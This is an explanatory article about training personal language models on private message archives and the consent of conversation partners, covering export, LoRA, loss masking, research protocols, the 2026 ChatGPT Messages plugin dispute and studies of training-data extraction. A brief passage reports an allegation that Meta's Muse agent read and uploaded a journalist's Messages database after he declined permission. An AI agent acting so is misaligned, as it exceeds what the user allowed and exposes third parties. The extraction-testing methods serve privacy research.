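# Consent of conversation partners when people train AI models on their private message histories

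## How does a private message archive become a model, and whose words are in it?

A personal model is a language model adapted to write as one particular person. The material usually comes from years of that person's private messages, which messaging services store and let users download. The owner is the person who exports the messages and builds the model. The exported collection, or message archive, holds both sides of each conversation, so it contains the words of friends, relatives, colleagues and former lovers, as well as anything they and the owner wrote about people who never took part. Conversation partners are all the people other than the owner whose messages or affairs are in the archive. The owner alone decides what happens to the archive.

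Owners build such models to draft replies in their own style, amuse their friends or see how they come across to others. A few want a digital double that answers in place of the person it imitates. An owner can consent only to the use of their own messages. Technical choices, some very small, determine how a partner's messages are used. The partner's words can serve as context for the owner's replies, as text the model learns to produce, or as passages a program looks up and pastes in.

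### From export to training record

Exporting messages takes little skill. Apple's iMessage keeps its history on a Mac in an ordinary database file, which Miller (2023) searched with standard database commands in *Replacing my best friends with an LLM*. WhatsApp has an "Export Chat" function, and Telegram can save all of a user's chats to a structured text file. Facebook, Instagram and the dating apps supply copies on request because data protection law requires them to give users their own data.

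Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, used most of these routes to collect the lead author's messages from six services. They gave the archive to a system that had to pass for him in the paper's Personal Imitation Game, a test of whether friends can tell a person from an imitator. Tinder and Hinge exported only the messages he had sent. A platform can evidently give users their data without their conversation partners' messages, although most include them.

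Cleaning comes next. Wellyanto and colleagues put dates and names into one format and stripped out links, pictures and automated notices. They replaced every sender's name with a code, and the lead author removed sensitive conversations by hand. WeClone, a free software kit for building a personal model, automates part of this work. Its filter deletes phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers, place names, ages and similar details, and the user can add a list of blocked words. According to the kit's documentation, the filter will not catch everything. Even a perfect filter of this type would remove only identifiers, so a message such as "the biopsy came back and it's bad" would stay in.

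The builder then has to divide the continuous log into conversations, usually at gaps between messages. Miller started a new conversation after a gap of four hours, and *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) used six. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used shorter intervals on about ten years of a volunteer's chats. It merged consecutive messages from one sender if they came within two minutes of each other, and paired a message with its answer if the answer came within five. It also removed repetitive, empty replies, which left 12,151 conversations with 72,652 messages, or 1.16 million tokens (the word pieces a language model processes). Each exchange now consists of a context (the messages so far) and a reply.

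### Fine-tuning and retrieval

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, and then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the right token becomes more likely. The size of the error is the loss:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given the preceding tokens. With natural logarithms, a token adds 6.9 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one in a thousand, but only 0.7 if the probability was one in two. The factor mₜ is 1 for tokens that count toward the loss and 0 for tokens the builder has excluded, a technique called loss masking. The model still uses masked tokens as context, but training does not correct it for failing to predict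 them.

Hardly anyone trains a model on chats from nothing. Builders take a general model and continue its training on the archive, which is fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, and it needs a lot of memory: as Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) explain in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, the computer has to hold three additional values for each weight while it trains. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of that cost. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ as it was and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

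W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with r very small. Training changes only B and A, and their product is multiplied by α/r, where α is a constant. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) used r = 8 and α = 32, which multiplies the product by four. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, r = 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported up to 10,000 times fewer trained weights for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights.

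With private chats, LoRA often gives better results than full fine-tuning and costs less. Guo and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on the ten-year archive made their model substantially worse. In the *IMPersona* experiments, LoRA helped preserve the base model's general conversational ability, and the fully fine-tuned versions changed the subject at random more often. Alex (2024), a hobbyist, reports in *I Fine-Tuned an LLM With My Telegram Chat History* that full fine-tuning produced better Russian, but the base model knew Russian poorly, and Alex did not think the overall gain was large.

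Retrieval involves no training. A program cuts the archive into chunks and converts each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When a new message arrives, the program finds the chunks closest to it in meaning and puts them in the prompt, with an instruction to answer as the owner would. Wellyanto and colleagues built their imitator this way, using chunks of 500 tokens and the 50 best matches for every reply. Old messages made up about 25,000 of the 31,000 tokens in a typical prompt. The chunks held both sides of the old conversations, so the system sent partners' sentences, with names replaced by codes, to Google's Gemini model each time it composed a reply.

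*CloneBot* (Weitzman and Jeon, 2021) describes an earlier, cruder design in which a program finds the old message most similar to the new one and returns whatever the imitated person wrote after it, so no language model is needed to write the answer. Builders now often combine the two approaches. When Guo and colleagues compared LoRA, retrieval and mixtures of the two on the same archive, LoRA mainly contributed the tone of everyday chat, while retrieval mainly contributed the person's opinions and preferences.

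### One exchange, two ways of training on it

In an invented example, Tom, the owner, asks his friend Nadia, "how did it go at the hospital?" She tells him, and he answers. Miller's format, which has an instruction, an input and an output, would turn this exchange into a record like the one below. The last two columns give the value of mₜ under the two common designs.

| Field | Text | Loss on the owner's reply only | Loss on both speakers |
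|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Write the next message as Tom. He is chatting with Nadia. | 0 | 0 |
| Context | it's MS. haven't told anyone at work yet | 0 | 1 |
| Reply | oh nadia. my aunt has had MS for 20 years and she still cycles. want me to come over? | 1 | 1 |

Shi and colleagues used the reply-only design, in which the model receives the context and is trained to produce the person's actual reply. Training therefore never rewards Tom's model for producing Nadia's sentence, but her sentence still influences the weights, because every correction depends on the context in which Tom's words appeared. Her diagnosis is also in the target, since Tom repeats it, so the model is trained to write "MS" to Nadia in his voice. The reply also discloses the illness of Tom's aunt, who is a conversation partner even though she never sent a message in this chat. Masking by speaker keeps other people's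 messages out of the target, but not what Tom's replies reveal about them.

When the loss is computed on both speakers' messages, the model is trained to predict Nadia's message too. Her message follows Tom's question about the hospital in the log, so training raises the probability that the model, writing as Nadia, will answer that question with "it's MS". Experiments have to measure how often a model reproduces such details.

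Alex chose the second design to get a model that could play "not only as me but also as my frequent conversational partners". The Telegram export contained 15,789 sessions from 466 chats, with an average of 8.5 messages per session. Alex labelled each message with its sender's name and computed the loss on everyone's messages but not on the labels, because guessing who speaks next is easy and teaches the model little. Alex then tested the model by chatting as various friends with a simulated Alex, and afterwards as Alex with simulated friends. At the end of the write-up, Alex reconsiders the design on technical grounds, suggesting that training on one person's replies might work better than trying to learn everyone's.

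Other builders have imitated their conversation partners in different ways. Miller trained one model to play all the members of a group chat, which seemed easier and cheaper than training a separate model for each friend. *The Logistics Gap*, an undated post by another hobbyist, describes two models trained on one set of chats between two people. Each person's messages were the target for one of the models, so neither person's messages served only as context. Neither approach requires a different archive or more computing skill than modeling oneself, because the archive already contains the friends' messages.

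### Whose words they are

The archive in *Who are you?* is the best-documented example of an ordinary person's message history. It runs from 2013 to 2024 and contains 434,085 messages in 4,637 conversations with 2,949 other people. The owner sent 38.9% of the messages, and the other people sent the rest, about 265,000. Tinder and Hinge supplied only the owner's messages, and without those two services his share drops to about 38%.

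A few people account for much of the text. The average conversation has 94 messages, but the median has five, and the longest has 10,004. Roughly half of the conversations began and ended within a day. Tinder supplied more than a quarter of the conversations but just over 1% of the messages. The archive thus records a handful of long relationships with friends, family and romantic partners, and brief exchanges with a great many other people. The figure of 2,949 counts only people who took part in the chats, so it would not include someone in the position of Tom's aunt.

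One archive cannot establish what is typical, and a 29-year-old computer scientist in the United States may write to more people than most. But other archives are also large. Weitzman extracted 195,331 texts from six years of iMessage, and the senders included 2,601 phone numbers, some of which belonged to companies sending login codes. If everyone contributes equally, other people write half of the words in a two-person chat and five sixths in a group of six, so we should expect anyone who talks in groups to send well under half of the messages in their archive.

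### From hobby projects to packaged tools

People were training models on their private messages years before the present generation of chatbots. Svilen Todorov fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on 14 megabytes of Facebook chats. Todorov recounts in *Talking to Myself* that the training took more than a month on Google's free Colab service. Todorov wanted to bounce ideas off a second self and to talk to "arbitrary friends". The model drifted into intimate subjects so readily that Todorov had to restart the published conversations twice. Weitzman and Jeon, at Stanford, built their versions in early 2021 and connected one to Weitzman's live iMessage account, where it answered a dozen real people.

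In April 2023, Miller trained a larger model, a version of Meta's LLaMA, on 488,000 messages from a group chat with five college friends. The chat was seven years old and still active. Training took a few hours on four rented processors. Miller then built a copy of the iMessage screen so that the friends could talk to their imitations. In November of that year, Willison (2023), in *Fine-tuning GPT3.5-turbo based on 140k slack messages*, reported that Ross Lazerowitz had paid $83.20 to train a model on 140,000 messages from the workplace chat service Slack. Lazerowitz used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which meant sending the messages to the company. Edward Donner, whose blog series began in January 2024, trained Meta's Llama 2 on 240,000 texts. In Donner's first attempts, according to *The Logistics Gap*, simulated colleagues kept rescheduling meetings and a simulated partner kept debating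 lunch.

By mid-2024, training a model on a message archive could cost only a few dollars. Alex's LoRA run took five and a half hours on one rented graphics card and cost $2; full fine-tuning on eight much larger processors took 20 minutes and cost $3. Both figures exclude failed attempts. Shi and colleagues reported a computing cost below $5, and their model matched the best prompt-only system with 500 training examples. The retrieval system in *Who are you?* took about four hours to index the entire archive, and each call to Gemini cost 3.9 cents.

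WeClone handles the whole process, from a Telegram export to a chatbot that replies on Telegram, Discord or Slack. The user edits a settings file and enters a few commands. By default, WeClone uses LoRA to fine-tune a model with seven billion weights. It estimates that this takes 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, or six with the weights compressed to four bits, which a gaming computer can manage. Its disclaimer leaves the user to get "appropriate authorization" from the people in the data.

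A phone may soon be enough to train a model on a message archive. In October 2026 Geyko and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-weight model with LoRA on an iPhone 17 Pro, and the results matched those of adapters trained on a server. Training on 405 records used about half a battery charge, while training on 987 records emptied the battery before it finished. The records were product reviews, so the experiment did not test training on chats, but total time and energy rose in proportion to the amount of text, at about 0.01 seconds and 0.04 joules per token. At that rate, one pass over the 1.16 million tokens of Guo's ten-year archive would take a little over three hours and about four fifths of a charge. Because no message would have to leave the phone, conversation partners would be protected from a cloud company, but not from the phone's owner.

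In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search the messages on a user's Mac, which gives the user the retrieval part of a personal model without having to build anything. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the plugin runs locally by default, reads messages only when the user asks it to, and does not automatically upload or index the history. The other people in those conversations receive no notice when a user turns the plugin on.

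Some of the newest tools imitate the owner's conversation partner instead of the owner. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026), in *分手后最狠的一招* (roughly, "the harshest move after a breakup"), described an open-source project called "Ex-partner.skill". The user uploads the couple's chat logs, adds the former partner's nickname, character traits and a timeline of the relationship, and gets a digital double of the former partner. Its developer, Xiaoman, had first wanted to talk to her dead grandmother, and published the tool after seeing similar projects such as "colleague.skill". Some users found its replies too fast to be believable and added a delay of several minutes between messages. Others connected it to WeChat so that the former partner's picture would appear again with a new greeting.

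## Have conversation partners been asked so far?

Some researchers who build models from private chats asked everyone whose messages they used. Others got only the agreement of the message history's owner, then removed names and deleted data. Hobbyists who publish their tools tend to leave it to users to ask for consent. Conversation partners got more public attention in August 2026, when OpenAI released its plugin for Apple Messages.

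### Studies that asked

Shi and colleagues set the strictest rule in *IMPersona*, which imitated 12 people. They required explicit permission from those 12 and everyone they had exchanged messages with, and left out the messages of anyone who had not agreed. The 12 participants ran the processing scripts themselves, so the researchers never saw the raw messages or the intermediate files. Each participant also controlled what the model sent out during the tests. When the researchers later read test conversations for their analysis, they discarded any they did not have explicit consent to analyse.

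A builder who follows this rule loses some of the archive but may not need all of it, since 500 examples, all from chats with partners who had agreed, were enough to match the best prompt-only system.

It is less clear what the partners agreed to. The study's ethics statement doesn't include what the researchers told them or how many refused. Partners might have wanted to know which companies would handle their words. Shi and colleagues quote their training cost for computers rented from Together AI, and the prompt-only systems were commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which received an excerpt of 15 to 38 messages from a real chat. Someone could be willing to help a friend with a university experiment but still object to these companies handling their messages. The rule also covers only people who sent messages. In the example of Tom and Nadia, the researchers would have asked Nadia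 for consent to use the messages about her diagnosis, but nobody would have asked Tom's aunt about hers.

Consent was easier to get for *Modeling Real-Time Interactive Conversations as Timed Diarized Transcripts* (Tanzer, Ahdritz and Melas-Kyriazi, 2024), because the two people in the chat were the paper's first two authors. They trained models on nine years of their own instant messages, almost 1.4 million in all, to simulate both sides of a conversation, including the pauses. Both consented, and they released neither the messages nor the trained model. Their consent was about as well informed as consent can be, since each understood the method and could see what the model wrote in his name.

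Even so, the models picked up facts about people who took no part in the chat. Tanzer and colleagues mention that their models sometimes mixed up the speakers, so that the simulated version of one friend talked about having a sister when only the other friend had one. That detail is trivial, but nine years of messages between two friends will contain less trivial facts about other people, and the friends' consent does not cover those people.

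Both teams published their code and invited others to repeat the work with their own messages, but neither invitation mentions asking conversation partners for consent. The consent obtained for the original studies does not cover the conversation partners of people who reuse the code.

### Protecting partners without asking them

The archive in the Personal Imitation Game involved 2,949 conversation partners who, as Wellyanto and colleagues write, "have not explicitly consented". In place of consent they used a protocol adapted from autoethnography, a research method in which scholars study their own lives and therefore often write about relatives and friends. It worked as follows:

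1. Only the lead author, whose archive it was, read other people's messages. The raw messages never left his own device.
2. He removed sensitive conversations by hand. Once codes had replaced the senders' names, the team deleted the list that linked them to names and phone numbers.
3. Only the processed messages went to Google's cloud, under a paid account whose terms state that Google does not use prompts or responses to improve its products.
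4. The system looked messages up and did no training on them. The researchers also undertook not to analyse or link information about the partners.
5. During each game a facilitator watched the chat and could stop it if the system mentioned, for example, a friend's name. The researchers reported no such incident.
6. At the end of the study they destroyed the processed messages and the search index, so nobody can run the system again, including its builders.

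The fourth and sixth steps depend on each other. Because the system only looked up messages, deleting the index removed the partners' words from it. If a model had been fine-tuned on the messages, that model and every copy of its weights would also have had to be deleted.

Wellyanto and colleagues also worked under an institutional review board, the committee that reviews research on human subjects at American universities. Both approvals they describe concerned the people who played the game. The board exempted the first study, in which humans imitated one another, from full review. For the second, it allowed the researchers to conceal until the debriefing that one player was an AI. The participants in that study were 20 of the lead author's friends, some of whom had presumably written messages in the archive. If so, they are the only conversation partners who learned about the system, as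 far as the paper records, and they learned after it had imitated their friend to them.

The protocol's weak point is that one person made every judgement about what was sensitive. The lead author reread exchanges with former romantic partners and confidences from close friends, some of whom had died, and found the work emotionally hard. He was evidently conscientious, but a former girlfriend might have removed different conversations. She might have minded most about something he considered harmless, and replacing her name with a code does little to address that.

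The lead author could have asked some of his conversation partners for consent, though not any who had died, and tracking down every Tinder match from the past decade would have been unreasonable. A quarter of the conversations had two messages or fewer, half had five or fewer, and three quarters had 20 or fewer, so the shortest three quarters held at most about 7% of the messages. He could have dropped all of these, losing little text, then asked the people in the remaining 1,160 or so and excluded anyone who refused or did not answer, as Shi and colleagues did. That is still a lot of people to contact, but a few dozen of the longest conversations might have supplied enough text.

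The *Individual Turing Test* gives much less detail, although in this study the messages did train a model. Guo and colleagues write that a volunteer contributed the ten-year archive, that an unnamed organisation gave ethical approval, and that they anonymised the messages and removed sensitive personal information. They do not mention whether anyone asked the volunteer's conversation partners, told them about the study or left any of them out. They also do not say what happened to the archive and the trained models afterwards. The paper is short, and the omission does not prove that nobody asked the partners, but "volunteer" describes only the person who handed over the archive.

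Seven of the volunteer's acquaintances, each a friend for at least three years, judged the model's replies. Some of them may also have messages in the archive, but agreeing to rank replies does not mean agreeing to have those messages used to produce the replies.

### What hobby projects tell their users

The clearest instruction to ask conversation partners for permission is in a hobbyist tutorial by a French scientist, *Crafting a Personalized Language Model from Instant Messaging Conversations* (2023). It explains how to export a WhatsApp chat with one other person and fine-tune GPT-3 on it through OpenAI's service. The author tells readers to ask the other person's permission before they start and to be "explicit about the privacy and moral implications".

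The advice suits the tutorial because the model can imitate either person. One version, tuned to a friend the author calls snarky, answered a leading question with "No." The tutorial also suggests prompting the model to describe one person's personality and to list what the two used to talk about. A friend who agreed to "an experiment with our chats" might not expect a personality assessment.

The author also gives the commands for deleting the chat history from OpenAI's servers, warns that backups may exist, and recommends deleting the fine-tuned model after use. The author does not say whether the snarky friend had agreed.

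WeClone's disclaimer about "appropriate authorization" is vaguer. In both cases, users run the same commands and get the same model whether they have asked everyone or no one. With a tool such as "Ex-partner.skill", asking would also mean contacting the person the model is supposed to stand in for, and few users seem likely to do that.

### The dispute over ChatGPT and Apple Messages

OpenAI announced its Messages plugin on 20 August 2026, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists on digital security. The plugin can search a user's messages, summarise group chats, and draft and send replies. It covers Apple's iMessage as well as SMS and RCS, the standards for texts between iPhones and other phones. ChatGPT can also analyse the whole history and tell the user whom they talk to and what about. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who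 you talk to* called this considerably more revealing than help with writing a text.

The plugin reads messages but does not train a personal model on them. The dispute is still relevant because the same consent problem arises when one participant gives the plugin access to an archive that many people wrote.

In *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, Sataua (2026) reported for Fortune that the security specialist Paul Walsh had compared the plugin to spyware. Walsh described what would happen if he installed it: "Every single person I send a message to through iMessage will never know". Apple's encryption protects a message on its way between two devices, and the plugin reads it after it has arrived, so Walsh was not alleging that OpenAI had broken the encryption. People who chose an encrypted service for a sensitive conversation would keep trusting it without knowing that other software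 could now read their messages. The Next Web pointed out that one member who installs the plugin exposes the whole group chat.

Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought "spyware" was too strong a word, because spyware works without the user's permission and this feature stays off until the user turns it on. He still saw a significant risk. His point about permission is correct for the owner of the Mac. The comparison to spyware is harder to dismiss for conversation partners, who have given no permission and have no setting to change.

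OpenAI replied that the plugin works locally, with permission and on request. The user has to install it and approve three kinds of access to the Mac. When the user asks about one contact, for example, ChatGPT reads that contact's thread. Conversations with ChatGPT, including any messages quoted in them, stay on the computer by default. If the user chooses to store a conversation in the cloud, the quoted messages are stored there too and can remain until the user deletes them. They may also contribute to the "Memories" that ChatGPT keeps about the user.

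"Locally" describes where the messages are stored, but not where the model processes them. The Next Web noted that the model produces the summaries, and that OpenAI's release notes did not specify which parts of a conversation leave the Mac for processing. The Freedom of the Press Foundation said more bluntly that when anyone uses ChatGPT, OpenAI processes the conversation. OpenAI's reply addresses the fear that the company copies whole archives as soon as someone installs the plugin, but not Walsh's main complaint, because every safeguard it describes is a choice for the user and none informs the other people in the conversations.

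The same is true of outgoing messages. By default, ChatGPT needs the user's approval to send each one, but the user can switch to automatic sending, and OpenAI acknowledges that some tasks can disable the approval prompt. A friend may then receive a text that ChatGPT wrote and sent.

The best counterargument is that recipients have always been able to betray a confidence. The Freedom of the Press Foundation called this "a human trust problem" and observed that a contact could just as easily take screenshots, even of messages on the encrypted service Signal, and store them with any cloud company. Banning the plugin would therefore not make anyone's messages safe. But a person who takes a screenshot chooses a particular message to share, while a plugin user approves access once and can then search years of conversations, including many they have forgotten. Walsh similarly distinguished breaking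 someone's trust from letting a third party into the conversation.

The foundation also pointed readers to a similar feature that Apple planned for Siri in its autumn 2026 software. Apple designed it so that the company itself could not see users' requests. That would address the worry about OpenAI, but one participant would still decide whether to use it.

In October 2026 Apple announced that Mac users will have to take a more explicit step to grant Full Disk Access, one of the three permissions the plugin needs (Levytam, 2026, *Apple to Require More Explicit Action for Full Disk Access on Mac*). Apple complained that some developers were exposing files, mail and messages without users' "full knowledge and understanding". Heer (2026) reproduced the announcement in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* and read it as a response to the journalist Jason Aten, who had accused Meta's AI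 agent, Muse, of reading and uploading his Messages database without permission. Meta answered that Muse needs both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages setting. Aten said he had declined that setting and later found it switched on. Heer considered the circumstances still unclear.

If Aten is right, even the owner's permission can fail, and conversation partners have nothing else to rely on. Apple's change should make accidental access less likely, but Apple's stated concern is what users know. A user can still deliberately grant access without telling anyone.

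### How conversation partners feel about it

Objections to the plugin came mainly from security specialists, technology writers and social media users. Wellyanto and colleagues cite two posts on X as examples of people criticizing the plugin on behalf of conversation partners. They conclude that partners should at least be notified, although their own protocol did not include notification.

The few critics show that the objection exists and why somemight hold it, but not how many conversation partners share it, or whether people who dislike a chatbot searching their messages would dislike a model trained on those messages more or less. Refusals would be better evidence because they show what people do when a friend actually asks. Shi and colleagues could have counted them, but the count would have come from friends and relatives of people taking part in a Princeton study, who probably agree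 more readily than a former partner or an old colleague would.

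## Can a partner's words be recovered from the trained model?

A program that uses retrieval stores the partner's messages as text, so anyone who obtains its files can read them. A fine-tuned model consists only of weights, so researchers have to test what it retains. They have recovered a third or more of the phone numbers that occurred just once in a training set of office emails, by giving the model the words that came before each number. The evidence of recovery is much weaker for text the model uses only as context, which is how loss masking treats a partner's messages.

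### Memorisation, extraction and coincidence

A model has memorised a training text when its weights store particular details from that text. Extraction means getting those details out by prompting the model. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorisation, which is a property of the model, from extraction, which concerns its output. A failed attempt at extraction therefore does not show that the model hasn't stored a message, because the people testing it may not have tried the right prompt.

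Text that appears to have been recovered may also be a coincidence. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they call it extraction, because a shorter match may be a common phrase or the prompt may have given it away. Cooper criticised a paper that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books from fine-tuned models. The paper counted matches as short as five words, anywhere in the book, across 100 outputs for every excerpt. Those outputs contained roughly a hundred times as much text as the book. With that much text, a phrase such as "two cups on the table" can easily turn up even if the model has memorised nothing. Cooper accepts that the paper also found genuine copying, with some passages running to hundreds of words.

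Private messages rarely reach 50 tokens. In the ten-year archive that Guo and colleagues used, the average was 16. A short match can still be convincing if it would be very unlikely otherwise: nobody gets all the digits of a phone number right by luck, but "it's MS" is a plausible thing for anyone to write after a hospital visit. To find out whether the training text made the difference, a tester needs a model that never trained on it. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, a thesis on fine-tuned medical models, gives this definition of "counterfactual" memorisation:

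mem(x) = E[M(trained with x)] − E[M(trained without x)]

M measures how well a model does on the text x, for example by the probability it assigns to x. E is the average over many training runs on different selections of the data. Training that many models is expensive, so a tester may instead compare the fine-tuned model with its base model. That comparison is less exact because it also includes the effect of Tom's other chats. Those chats would teach a model how he and his friends write, and that his family talks about MS, so "it's MS" could become more likely even if he had left Nadia's message out.

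### The true-prefix test and exposure

The usual test for a short secret is the true-prefix test. The tester gives the model the exact text that preceded the secret in the training data and checks whether the model's likeliest continuation is the secret. In symbols, a secret s that followed the text c is extractable if

s = argmax p(s′ | c)

where s′ runs over all strings with the same number of tokens as s. There are far too many strings to try, so testers generally take the likeliest token at each step, which is called greedy decoding. For Nadia's diagnosis, c would be Tom's question about the hospital followed by "it's", and "MS" would be a hit.

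The true-prefix test gives only a yes or a no. Exposure measures how close the model comes:

exposure(r) = log₂|R| − log₂ rank(r)

R is the set of all candidate secrets and |R| is their number. To find the rank of the true secret r, the tester sorts the candidates by the probability the model assigns to each.

Suppose Nadia once texted Tom a four-digit door code. There are 10,000 possible codes, so the exposure in bits is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3, minus log₂ of the true code's rank. If the model ranks the true code first, the exposure is 13.3 bits, the maximum. At rank 100 it is about 6.6 bits, at rank 5,000 it is one bit, and in last place it is zero. A model that had learned nothing about the code would rank it at random, giving an average exposure of 1.4 bits.

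Each extra bit halves the number of codes a burglar would have to try. The true-prefix test counts a code ranked 100th as a miss, although a burglar who followed the model's ranking would need 100 attempts instead of up to 10,000.

Savine describes exposure as a measure for "canaries", which are invented secrets that the tester plants in the training data. Before training, a random canary is no more likely than the other candidates. Real secrets are often easier to guess. If Nadia's code is 1234, for example, many models will rank it high without having seen her message. If the secret is a diagnosis, the tester also has to choose which illnesses to include as candidates. Comparing exposure before and after fine-tuning accounts for popular codes, but not for the choice of candidates. Calculating exposure also requires the model's probabilities, which are available to the owner and anyone else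 with a copy of the weights, but not to someone who only chats with the model on Telegram.

### Details that appear only in the context

With loss masking, Nadia's message serves only as context. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar case, using tasks in which personal details (names, addresses and dates) appeared in the input but not in the desired output.

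Their most useful dataset for this question contains 26,306 discharge letters from a German hospital. The models had to write the plan for a patient's further care, and the researchers had masked any personal details in the plans. The models also turned 2,553 pathology reports into short structured records and sorted about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages into 52 types. The researchers trained the models with a memory-saving form of LoRA, usually with r = 8, for 10 to 25 passes over the data.

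The researchers then prompted each model with the 50 tokens before a person's name. On the discharge letters, the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, produced only one correct name, and five fine-tuned versions produced zero to two each. An easier, "enhanced" version of the test added the first letter of the name to the prompt. The table shows the results, with the number of different names in brackets.

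| Model | Hits before fine-tuning | Hits after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |

For Llama 3.2 1B, hits rose from 25 to 91 after fine-tuning, but the number of different names stayed at 15. One name that recurs in many letters, such as a senior doctor's, can account for many hits. The 91 is also unusually high. When Szep and colleagues repeated the training four times with different random starting values, they got 29 to 36 hits on 12 to 15 names. All five results are above the base model's 25 hits, so fine-tuning probably had some effect. It did not increase the number of people whose names came out, although the 15 names after training may not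 be the same 15 as before.

The three largest models produced fewer correct names after fine-tuning than before. Gemma 3 12B's 36 correct names after fine-tuning don't by themselves show a serious leak, because it had produced 44 before training on any of the letters. Presumably, many German names are easy to predict from the context and an initial.

The researchers also tried prompts that described the task as recovering lost data, and counted any name that occurred anywhere in the letters. Prompted this way, the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B matched 18,232 different names, and the base model matched 17,780. The fine-tuned model's count was about four times as high as with the plain text, and the researchers concluded that the true-prefix test underestimates memorisation. That may be so, but most of the increase must come from getting the model to write many names, some of which will match a name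 in 26,000 letters by chance.

The hit counts could miss one sign of memorisation. After fine-tuning, the model assigned clearly higher probabilities to the true names, which would raise their exposure, but those names seldom became its first choice. The comparison with the base model cannot rule out that the model merely learned how discharge letters are written, which might also make it more confident about names in letters it had never seen.

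Szep and colleagues do not say whether they excluded the input from the loss, so it is unclear how far their results apply to chats. If the loss covered the input, the models were trained to predict the names, and the experiment did not test loss masking. The masked plans may also have lowered the counts, because the fine-tuned model learned to write placeholders where names would go. Tom's replies contain no placeholders unless he has run a filter over them.

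The study gives some reassurance about secrets that appear only on the partner's side of a masked conversation, but not about secrets the owner repeats, as Tom does when he answers Nadia.

### Free sampling from LoRA models

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about LoRA. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 on scientific papers from 2023, which GPT-2 cannot have seen in its original training. To study repetition, they kept the dataset the same size and replaced some texts with copies of others. At the highest setting, every text appeared 20 times, so the model trained on each one 200 times over ten passes.

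Each model then generated 1,000 texts, prompted only with a token that marks the start of a document, and a plagiarism detector checked them for exact copying, paraphrase and borrowed ideas. After full fine-tuning with 20 copies of each text, GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the four models, paraphrased its training data in over half of its outputs. With LoRA, the rate of copying stayed close to zero regardless of model size or number of copies.

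The detector might have missed looser resemblances, so Wang and Li also measured how similar in meaning each output was to the nearest training text. A score of 1 means identical, and they treated anything above 0.8 as a close match. They also ran this test on medical dialogues, which are more like private chats. After full fine-tuning on 10,000 patient-doctor exchanges, GPT-2's outputs had a median similarity of about 0.7. With LoRA, none reached 0.8. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger and newer model, fewer than five outputs exceeded 0.8 under any LoRA setting.

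These results are compatible with extraction from LoRA models in other studies, because Wang and Li did not give their models the beginning of a particular training text. Suppose a model trained on 12,151 conversations, the number in Guo's archive, is equally likely to start any of them when it writes freely, and that once it starts Nadia's, it has a one-in-three chance of getting her phone number right. Her phone number would have about a 3% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples written this way. Someone who can supply the beginning of her conversation has a one-in-three chance of getting it on the first attempt.

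The measures also differ. A plagiarism detector and a similarity score evaluate whole passages, so both would probably miss Nadia's real phone number if a model put it into an otherwise new message. Free sampling is a fair test of whether a personal model recites old chats unprompted, but a poor test of whether a determined person could recover a particular detail. Wang and Li leave open whether stronger attacks would succeed.

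### Phone numbers in the Enron emails

In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) gave their models the true preceding text. They used emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Researchers often use these real messages between colleagues because the archive is public.

The training set contained 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 chosen texts that each included a phone number. Half of the chosen texts appeared once, and the rest appeared two, three, four or five times, with 250 texts in each group. The researchers trained two small models with LoRA for three passes, so even a text that appeared once was used three times. They then prompted the models with the words before each phone number and counted a success only if every digit was right.

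| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

LoRA evidently did not prevent memorisation here. The phone numbers were in the text the models were trained to predict, as a partner's messages are when the builder computes the loss on both speakers.

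The published results do not include a base model's success rates for comparison. This matters for office email because people often put their phone number in their signature, so a number from one of the chosen texts could also appear in the ordinary emails or earlier in the same message. The rates for one copy may therefore overstate what a model retains from a single appearance.

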